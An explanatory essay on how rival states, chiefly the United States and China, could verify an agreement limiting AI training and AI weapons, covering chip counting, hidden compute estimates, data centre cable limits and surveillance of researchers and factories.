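# Brute-force verification of AI arms control: surveillance, data centre shutdowns, limits on chip connections and workload checks

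## What an agreement would forbid, and why rivals would have to check it

In arms control, rival states agree to limit some of their military power. Verification is how each state finds out whether the other is keeping its word, for instance by counting missiles on site or photographing their silos from orbit. Since about 2020, researchers in a small field have studied how two rivals that agreed to stop or slow some kind of artificial intelligence (AI) development could each check that the other had done so.

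"Brute-force verification" means checking compliance through coarse physical limits or intrusive surveillance, at high cost, without waiting for purpose-built secure chips. Inspectors might remove cables, shut down data centres or track where engineers go. The phrase is a description rather than an established term; people in the field mostly say "AI verification", whatever the method.

### Weapons, and research that speeds itself up

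An agreement might try to stop AI-assisted weapons that upset deterrence, or an intelligence explosion, or both.

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on the threat of retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major city to do so. AI could weaken that restraint. Software that tracked submarines and mobile launchers through masses of sensor data could make possible a disarming first strike, which destroys the other side's weapons before it can fire them. Swarms of drones that coordinate without pilots could overwhelm defences faster than commanders can react. A model that helps design pathogens could put a weapon of mass destruction within reach of a small group that no threat of retaliation deters. Fujimoto (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory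 in the US, argues that the speed, autonomy and possible unpredictability of military AI create ways for conflicts to escalate that traditional deterrence may handle badly.

Such weapons are hard to inspect. A drone with autonomous targeting software can look exactly like one without it, and no army will let a rival read its code. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, checks on AI development in data centres look possible within a few years of serious effort, while detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. So an agreement about weapons would probably have to rely on checks at the data centres where developers build the models and where the models do weapons research.

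An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Each generation helps design a better one, possibly too fast for people to supervise or even deliberate. The idea that states might control this by treaty is fairly old. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) describes a debate much like today's. Some authors wanted regulation to slow the field and allow more time for safety, while others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, often citing the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. The paper takes the view that the nuclear record cannot simply be applied to intelligent software, and examines how the software differs from nuclear weapons.

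On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds prototypes of such tools, so it has a stake in the demand for them. It lists claims that a state might want to prove, which suggest what the detailed terms of an agreement could be. One is that a given set of chips runs finished models and trains no new ones. Another is that the model in use, say for a company's internal AI research, is a specific one that has passed agreed tests. A third is that training uses only agreed code and data.

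A ban on training would still allow existing models to be used for research, including research on how to train their successors once the ban ends. A state that fears an intelligence explosion would also want limits on what the permitted models work on, but compliance with those limits is far harder to check than whether training is happening.

### Why neither side holds back alone

Suppose that both governments would rather live in a world where nobody races. Each may still race, because the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other does not. This is the assurance problem. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a "trust dilemma" and contrast it with the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Some invented numbers show the difference. They give what each outcome is worth to one state:

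| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

The state does better to hold back if it is sure its rival will too (4 against 3), and to race if it is sure its rival will race (2 against 0). When it is unsure, its choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will therefore both race if each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to hold back.

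Verification can help by giving each side evidence, which raises *p*. It also gives early warning, which makes betrayal less disastrous. If the state would notice cheating in time to catch up, the 0 in the table might become 1.5, and then a *p* of just over one third is enough.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the lone racer does best. If the 3 in the table were a 5, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and trust alone would not prevent a race. People disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman accept the racing advocates' premise that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) would bring decisive military advantage, which they say they assume rather than argue for. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma because racing is itself dangerous: a rival may attack the project before it is finished,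 the developers may lose control of the system, and even a controlled system may concentrate power so heavily that it ruins the democracy it was meant to protect. A government that thinks it can manage those dangers will put the value of racing alone at 5 rather than 3.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, in effect puts China in that position (NIPP, 2026). In its view, China knows it is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, and would gain most by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. Whether or not this is true, if either side believes it of the other, an agreement needs checks that would catch cheating early enough to make it pointless. That is a higher standard than reassuring two parties who already want to comply.

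States have reason not to open everything to inspection, because the inspector is a rival. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while efforts to limit the exposure leave doubt. The literature calls the party whose data centre is inspected the prover and the party that inspects it the verifier. Their interests here are opposed, though in a treaty between equals each state plays both roles.

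### A data centre in one picture

An AI data centre might be a warehouse with long rows of metal cabinets, called racks. Each rack holds AI chips with very dense wiring between them. Together, these chips have about as much processing power as 100 of Nvidia's H100s, a 2022 chip still used as a common unit. Two sets of cables leave every rack. Thick, fast cables run to the other racks and form the backend network. Thinner, ordinary cables form the frontend network, which carries questions and files in and answers out. Cables and switches that move data between chips are called interconnect.

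People in the field call the combined processing power of these chips "compute", and measure it by the number of chips or the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they carry out. A developer can use compute for two kinds of work.

Training makes a model more capable by changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers split the training data among the racks. Each rack computes a gradient, a long list of small corrections to the weights, and the racks then exchange gradients so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. This happens many thousands of times in a run. A gradient may take up 10 gigabytes or more, which is why developers buy the fast cables.

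Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. It requires little communication between racks, and the data going in and out is mostly text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay for verification specialists, estimates how much data this involves. Google had the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100 chips in late 2025, or some 30,000 racks, and processed 480 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a month. That is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, per rack per second. The fast cables between racks can carry around 400 gigabytes a second, twenty million times as much.

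Most of the quick technical checks exploit this gap. If the verifier can make sure that very little data moves between racks, customers still get answers, but the usual way of training models does not work.

Reinforcement learning complicates this somewhat. In this form of training, a model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a grader scores the attempt, which is called a rollout. The developer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the work is generating and scoring rollouts, which is all inference. A developer could in principle generate the rollouts on inspected racks and calculate the weight updates at a much smaller hidden site. The essay raises the concern that simple limits on communication would then hardly slow training.

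### Why the checks start from chips

Progress in AI also depends on people, data and algorithms, but a verifier can do little to monitor these. An algorithm fits on a memory stick or in someone's head. Chips are easier to monitor because they are physical objects, and frontier training uses tens of thousands of them or more, in buildings that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in use outside China, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures chips for Nvidia and most of its competitors. The two companies' sales records are a natural place to start counting chips.

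Supporters of verification compare chips to the fissile material in nuclear arms control, a scarce ingredient that inspectors can track. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of one draft scheme for checking data centres, relies on this analogy and on the decades in which Washington and Moscow made deals without trusting each other. NIPP rejects the analogy. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that one can count and cap, and that the real contest is over industrial inputs. This is a fair objection to counting "AIs", but a weaker one to counting chips, since compute is the first input NIPP lists.

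The objection does apply to how chips are used. The same rack can be used to answer customers' emails in the morning and to work on a pathogen in the afternoon. A census of chips can't distinguish between the two, so verifiers also need to check what the chips are doing. A census can also miss some chips. Unmonitored compute, meaning AI chips that the verifier does not know of or cannot check, limits every measure listed below.

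### Crude checks now, or secure chips later

The more elegant approach is to build the check into the chip. A secure chip could report its location and the kind of work it does, in a form that its owner cannot fake and that reveals little else. But a change to the die, the piece of silicon itself, takes more than two years to get from design to shipment. If work began at the end of 2026, the new chips would reach customers in 2029 at the earliest, and the change would probably miss Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028. Developers would then need time to put the new chips to use (about a year passed between the release of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the first models trained on them), and the millions of chips already sold would still lack the feature.

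Less ambitious changes are faster. Engineers could add a small auxiliary chip to the circuit board in a few months, and new firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, takes a month or two. The auxiliary chip might fingerprint every set of weights that the main chip loads. A few thousand distinct fingerprints would be consistent with inference, while an enormous number would suggest that the weights keep changing, as they do in training. But the prover has these boards in its own building and can tamper with them, so a suspicious verifier would first want to know a good deal about their physical security.

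Brute-force verification leaves the chips as they are. The main measures are these:

- Each state watches the people, laboratories and factories that a secret AI project would need.
- The prover switches data centres off, and the verifier makes sure that they stay off.
- Technicians remove the fast cables between racks, or fit devices that hold the traffic to a low limit.
- Network taps, devices that record the traffic on a cable or a fingerprint of it, supply samples for recomputation, in which the verifier runs a recorded computation again to see whether it gives the recorded output.
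- In a memory wipe the prover overwrites a rack's memory and proves that nothing undeclared is left in it.
- The verifier adds up the processing or memory that the declared work requires and compares the sum with what the racks can supply, so that little capacity remains for anything else.

These measures are not equally ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates removing cables and imposing simple traffic limits as achievable with a year's notice, recomputation and work accounting as probably achievable, and memory wipes as perhaps impractical. It treats them all as a stopgap while governments work on security features in the chips. Aggressive versions of the technical checks might hold training back for at least a year, by which time governments might have had two years in total for that work. The figures rest on about a week of study, so they are best read as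 an informed guess. Two years would also be slightly too short if the new chips take until 2029.

### Where diplomacy stands

No agreement between the United States and China limits the training of AI models. There are only a few promises and channels, most of them from the second half of 2026.

The oldest promise dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes it as the first such agreement between the two powers, reached after China had reportedly resisted all nuclear arms talks for months. Under Donald Trump, the two governments decided at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The first session took place in September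 as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced eight "deliverables and understandings", listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh sets up a US-China AI Dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An incident channel is useful in a crisis, but each government chooses what to report through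 it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne reported his account in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This promise is wider than the one from Lima, and it is hard to check because a verifier would have to see inside the other side's command system. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two presidents and Vladimir Putin also issued a declaration in Shenzhen, printed in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which promises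 a dialogue on nuclear risks and does not mention AI.

The two governments are still competing on development itself. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The detailed designs for an agreement to limit training come from outside government. They include a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and "Plan A" from the scenario AI 2040.

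## Hidden chips and how much cheating a check may miss

Both drafts start with locating the chips. A limit on one data centre achieves little if the rival has a secret one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the institute's draft, would have states track chips and includes an appendix on finding those already sold. Under Plan A, the United States and China would each want to know where almost all of the other's chips are.

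Unmonitored compute includes chips in a secret bunker, and also chips in a well-known military laboratory that inspectors may not enter.

### Why hidden chips cap every other measure

Suppose that a country hides a share *d* of its compute. On the rest, the verifier imposes some measure that makes training *s* times slower. (How large *s* can be depends mostly on the limits placed on connections between chips.) The country then has this fraction of its original training compute left:

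*d* + (1 − *d*)/*s*

Dividing 1 by this fraction gives the overall slowdown. With 5 per cent of chips hidden and *s* = 1,000, the hidden chips contribute 0.05 and the others contribute 0.00095. The sum is about 0.051, so training is about 20 times slower. Almost all of the remaining training happens on the hidden chips.

The table gives the overall slowdown for other values. In the last column, the measure works perfectly and no training happens on monitored chips, so the slowdown is 1/*d*.

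| Hidden share *d* | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 | Perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5% | 7 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.5% | 9 | 40 | 63 | 67 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

A verifier can use this to decide where to spend effort. If 5 per cent of chips are hidden, raising *s* from 100 to 1,000 improves the slowdown from 17 to 20, while finding half of the hidden chips improves it from 17 to 29. If 0.1 per cent are hidden, the same increase in *s* improves the slowdown from 91 to 500, while finding more hidden chips barely improves it.

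The formula assumes that training speed is proportional to compute, and that a chip in a basement is as useful as one in a large data centre. Hidden chips would probably sit in small, scattered groups, which makes them somewhat less useful. But a secret project has no customers to serve, so it could use all its chips for research. In the world of AI 2040, only about half of all compute goes to AI research and development. If a country normally used half of its chips that way, a hidden 5 per cent would equal 10 per cent of its research compute, and training would slow by at most a factor of 10. Training 20 times slower would also slow progress by less than a factor of 20, because each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before.

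A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the hidden and monitored chips work separately. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, if a developer can generate useful rollouts on the monitored chips, get them past the verifier and train on them at the hidden site, training might continue about as efficiently as before. The slowdowns in the table therefore apply only if the verifier also stops the two groups of chips from working together.

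### Plan A in outline

Plan A is the most detailed published proposal for a deal of this kind. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a fictional history that runs from the present to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI development continues under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, and use them to work on making more powerful ones safe.

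Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the two sides would keep track of chips. They would first take joint control of new supply by telling the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each side would send auditors to check that they comply. They would also trace the chips already sold, then move nearly all chips, old and new, into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. The monitoring equipment for these sites does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to prepare.

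The equipment would be cheap by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, write that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The people who drew up the plan give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

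They also sketch alternatives, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*: sabotaging China's projects (Plan B), using America's lead to work on safety (C), racing (D), or shutting everything down (S). Plan S needs a good count of chips as much as Plan A does, because if all known chips are idle, a small hidden stock is the largest AI project in the world.

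### Counting from the factory

Chips are easiest to count where they are made. About 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, according to the United Nations (2025). An auditor at the factory gate can record each chip's serial number and destination. Inspectors can then account for chips much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. They take the number produced and subtract those found at declared sites and those proved destroyed, which leaves the number missing. Inspectors would want to see the remains of destroyed chips, because a state could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

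This works well for chips made after the agreement starts. For older chips, the verifier has to rely on records kept for other purposes, and some buyers deliberately stayed out of those records. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The paper's median estimate, which also allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90 per cent confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

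That range is a big problem for a verifier. On Epoch's figures, China's legal purchases and domestic production came to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that China also smuggled in 1.6 million and, on joining an agreement, declared only 660,000 of them. It would be hiding about a third of its compute, yet its declaration would match the best outside estimate. Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from Beijing, however, and an honest China could declare them all. The chips of 2025 will also matter less each year as the world's stock grows, provided that new ones are properly counted.

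Customs data can help, but so far they have revealed only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached China and Hong Kong through Malaysia, Vietnam and India from 2023 to 2025. At $40,000 per H100, that is about 335 chips, compared with Epoch's median estimate of 660,000. Sales records also tend to stop at the first buyer. C4ADS investigated Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. It found a complex network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

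### Inspections, satellites and informants

At a declared site, random inspection is very effective. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly replaced 1 per cent of them with dummies. An inspector who tests 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy. Inspectors therefore don't need to test every chip, but they must be free to choose which ones they test. Whether they may also visit undeclared sites is a harder question. Without that right, they can confirm that the declared chips are present but can't learn whether the prover has undeclared chips elsewhere.

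To find undeclared sites, a verifier would look for buildings that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch does this with public information. For Prometheus, a large Meta site in Ohio, Epoch combined land use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial images of the cooling equipment. It estimated the site's power use at 691 megawatts.

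An H100 with its share of the cooling and other equipment draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so half a million of them in one place would need roughly as much power as Prometheus and would be hard to miss. Splitting them across twenty sites of 35 megawatts each would make them much harder to pick out, since plenty of factories and ordinary data centres use that much. Newer chips do more work per watt, which makes the same amount of compute easier to hide. A state that planned ahead could also put its chips underground, next to an industrial plant that already had a large power supply. Permits are little help if the country forges them or does not publish them.

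Public information alone gives a poor count of the world's AI chips. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that its database of computing clusters covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total by processing power. It covered 43 per cent of Meta's total, but under 4 per cent of Google's own chips and about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Intelligence agencies can do better with classified imagery and intercepted messages, but outsiders don't know how much better.

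Inspectors could also estimate how much compute a country uses from the models it trains and serves. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* pairs a count of every chip that China might have obtained with a separate estimate of the compute it would need to train and serve its known models. Under an agreement, a similar comparison could provide a useful warning. If a country seems to have acquired many more chips than its known work requires, inspectors should ask where the rest are. But both estimates are very uncertain, and a gap of 5 per cent would be too small to detect.

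People who know about a hidden site may also talk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know and the size of what they are hiding. If each of 1,000 insiders had a one in a thousand chance of informing the other side in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63 per cent. With 100 insiders, it would be about 10 per cent. This assumes they decide independently, which is doubtful in a state that can threaten their families. Verifiers might also watch for researchers who have stopped publishing or moved away.

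### Small clusters

Every register of chips needs a lower limit, or inspectors would have to visit people's gaming computers. Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that ordinary chips are a poor substitute even in large numbers, because communication delays and limited memory make each one far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

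A government could instead buy real AI chips and keep each cluster just below the registration limit. If owners had to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents would take more than 31,000 separate clusters, and the purchases would probably show up in sales records. This is not a promising way to hide a project of that size, but it is more realistic for a few thousand chips, especially as developers get better at training over slow links.

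A limit on processing power alone has another weakness. Generating rollouts often depends more on the amount and speed of the chips' memory than on how much arithmetic they can do, so an owner could assemble chips with a lot of memory but modest processing power, stay under the limit, and still run a large model. A second limit, on memory, would deal with this. Sixteen H100s hold about 1.3 terabytes, and a model with a trillion weights needs about 1 terabyte at one byte per weight. If owners had to register any cluster with more than, say, half a terabyte, few unregistered clusters could hold such a model. The rule would have to count only the fast memory attached to AI chips, since many ordinary database servers have more than a terabyte of slower memory.

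### How large the hidden share might be

The published estimates of *d* range from 0.1 to 5 per cent, which correspond in the table to maximum slowdowns of 1,000 and 20 respectively. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates are percentages of different quantities.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses a figure of 5 per cent of one country's compute. Its author thinks it would be hard to know whether China's government had diverted that much to secret data centres. In support, the author claims that intelligence agencies' past counts of covert assets, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of 15 per cent. The author also expects chips to be easier to count than missiles.

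The 15 per cent figure is difficult to check. The essay does not specify which agencies or decades it covers, and agencies may not know their own record. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, observe that the US intelligence community does not systematically assess the accuracy of its estimates. Even if the figure is right, half of the counts were off by more than 15 per cent. Research on foreign nuclear programmes described at Good Authority, a political science website, suggests that large errors may be rare, but that since the 1960s agencies have underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. If chips are similar, a verifier should expect to undercount them more often than it overcounts them, which would help a country that cheats.

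Plan A's figures look much more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 per cent. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the Chinese effort and the American search are competent. The range is an 80 per cent confidence interval, so 0.1 per cent is the result if the search goes very well, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that China obtains more than 1.4 per cent.

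These are shares of the world's compute. Alexander concludes that the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, but this does not follow. If China owned a tenth of the world's AI chips, 1.4 per cent of the world's total would be 14 per cent of China's, and no measure could slow China's training by more than about 7 times, rather than 70. On the same assumption, the middle of Plan A's range is higher than the essay's 5 per cent. The share of China's compute is the right figure for judging how much an agreement slows China down, but the share of the world's compute is more relevant to whether a secret Chinese project could overtake the open projects elsewhere, which is the question Plan A mostly addresses.

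The scenario tests the plan against a smaller secret project than the supplement estimates. It assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The supplement's median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million, or 0.75 per cent, but the project in the story has only about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent. The supplement notes that its median makes no allowance for later detection, which is a reason to use a lower number, but the story's project still has only a third of the compute expected at the outset. Rodriguez and Cox put the share of AI compute in large data centres that states could declare at about 99 per cent. That figure describes where chips are now, when few owners have a reason to hide them, so it is weak evidence about what a determined government could hide.

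### Catching a cheat in time

Chips missed in the first count may still be found later. Suppose that a secret project has a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year. The other side has an 89 per cent chance of finding it in time if the project needs ten years to produce something dangerous, but only a 20 per cent chance if it needs one year. Whether the same inspectors and satellites are adequate may therefore depend on how fast the hidden chips can do harm.

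Astral Codex Ten cites a Plan A calculation that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The argument is that compute drives progress and the project would have only a small share of it. But the scenario's 500,000 H100-equivalents are still a lot of compute, about a quarter of everything China had at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, very large by the standards of 2025, in about two months. The decade is the time needed to get from a model like today's to something that could defeat a rival with far more chips, which is much harder to estimate than the length of a training run.

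How much cheating a check may miss depends partly on when the agreement starts and partly on algorithms. Plan A treats secret projects as a much greater worry if the deal comes in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when the cheat would already have AI systems able to do research. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter objects that researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make watching giant data centres pointless. Another replies that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. Plan A would hold back new algorithms and let the number of monitored chips grow, because a secret project can copy published ideas but not chips. Alexander accepts that the approach has a time limit. Once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous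 system, counting chips can no longer verify an agreement between states that distrust each other.

Responding to evidence also takes time. The supplement estimates how much China could take without leaving *unambiguous* evidence, but real evidence is likely to be ambiguous for a while. For example, a satellite might show a substation that seems too large for the cement works beside it. The United States might ask for an inspection, China might refuse on grounds of military secrecy, and American officials might then argue for months over whether the evidence justifies ending the treaty. If the dispute lasts six months and a training run on the hidden chips takes two, China could complete three runs before it is resolved.

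The injured state then has to catch up, and how quickly it can depends on what it gave up. It could be training again within weeks if it only unplugged cables and kept them in a warehouse, but it might need years if it dismantled its data centres, and would then have to discover the cheating that much earlier.

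## Mass surveillance of people, laboratories and factories

Some violations need only a few AI chips or none, so even a complete chip register would not be enough to verify every ban. To catch these violations, a verifier would have to watch the people who do the work and the places where they do it.

### Violations that a chip count misses

A small attack drone consists of motors, batteries, a camera and a circuit board, most of which hobby shops sell. A phone chip may be enough to recognise targets. A state that had promised not to build autonomous drones could buy the parts from dozens of ordinary suppliers and assemble them in a rented warehouse. Its register of data centre chips would still be accurate, so inspecting it would not reveal the drones.

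Inspecting the finished drones would not be enough either. The missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 stayed destroyed, but a technician could load autonomous targeting software onto a drone hours after an inspector had confirmed that it flew only under a pilot's control. Copying a one-gigabyte model over a 100-megabit-per-second link takes about 80 seconds.

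AI research can also need few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s cost about $320,000, could perform that many operations in roughly four days, and would fall below a registration limit of 16 H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

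Ambitious projects are easier to notice. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory that wants to push the frontier eventually has to test its ideas on many more chips. A ban on research is therefore easiest to break while ideas are new and unproven.

### Three grades of surveillance

Surveillance comes in roughly three grades, which differ in how many people they affect.

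- **Site surveillance** covers places that a state has declared, such as laboratories, drone factories and test ranges. Inspectors visit or live there, install cameras, read records and question staff.
- **Targeted surveillance** also follows particular people and purchases outside those places. The verifier might track a few thousand engineers, or every large order of a certain motor.
- **Population surveillance** covers everyone, all the time.

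Which grade a ban needs depends mainly on how many people could break it.

| What the agreement bans | Surveillance with a fair chance of catching it | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Site surveillance, with a chip count | Training on hidden chips |
| Military drones above an agreed number | Site surveillance of factories and depots; targeted surveillance of parts suppliers | Drones assembled from civilian goods |
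| Autonomous software on permitted drones | None; targeted surveillance of engineers and tests gives clues | Software loaded after the inspection |
| AI research at known companies | Site surveillance | Work that staff do elsewhere |
| AI research in a secret state project | Targeted surveillance | Small, disciplined teams |
| Weapons that almost anyone could make | Population surveillance | People whom the state exempts |

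A rival's inspectors can visit a factory, but no government would let them monitor its whole population. It would do that itself and pass on the results, which *Verification for International AI Governance* calls indirect verification. Verifiers tend to prefer direct access because it gives more reliable information, while provers tend to prefer an intermediary because it protects their secrets.

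### Checking a ban on weapons

The same Oxford report rates how well states could verify various kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious effort. The rating rises from "no" to "yes" for rules about computation in data centres, but only from "very limited" to "limited" for rules about AI-enabled weapons. Besides the political obstacles, the report points to technical problems specific to these weapons.

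To prove what software a drone runs, an army would have to let a rival inspect the drone or attach a device to it, and the proof would have to remain valid until the drone was used up. Few generals would accept a foreign device that might reveal a weapon's position or disable it. The report describes a similar case from nuclear history, in which the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its warheads, but the Pakistani government worried that it might let Washington block their use. No method available at the time could remove that doubt.

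States would probably have to settle for limits on things that inspectors can see, such as the number of drones, the factories that make them and large exercises. Engineers who want hundreds of drones to coordinate have to test them outdoors at some point, and satellites may record the tests. This could show that a state is working on swarms, but not that a human still approves each strike, which the two presidents reportedly promised at Shenzhen.

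Private citizens might add to the evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) examines how states could use public data and outside experts to check arms treaties. In its invented opening example, a blogger posts a satellite image of a new building, and engineers, regional specialists and native speakers together conclude that it looks suspicious. According to the report, such methods should help particularly with undeclared sites, but governments are unprepared for the privacy problems and for outside experts publicly disagreeing with conclusions that officials have reached in private. Experts looking for drone production would also have to sort through many more innocent purchases than those looking for nuclear weapons, because drone parts are much more common.

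### Checking a ban on research

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and uses the institute's draft treaty as a framework, but leaves open exactly which research the treaty should ban. The paper considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or activists with modest resources. It lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and informally ranks those in each group by their benefits and drawbacks.

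| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted review of code | Controlled work environments |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Securing existing algorithms and data |

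Five of the 28 may make violations rarer but produce little evidence that a rival could check, so they are not verification in the usual sense. They include training for researchers in what the rules allow and speeches by leaders who stress compliance.

Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding secret projects. Governments already know how to use both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. Targeted surveillance also looks manageable, since a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Scher expects a criminal ban to cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and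 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. The estimate is also less relevant to a secret state project, because the government would protect its staff.

Tougher measures have a mixed record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one. The convention also lets inspectors interview staff, but *Verification for International AI Governance* considers access to key personnel very hard to make credible when the stakes are high, since a government can choose and coach the people inspectors meet. Lie detectors would help little, because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are a reliable screening tool, even though the CIA requires its staff to take them.

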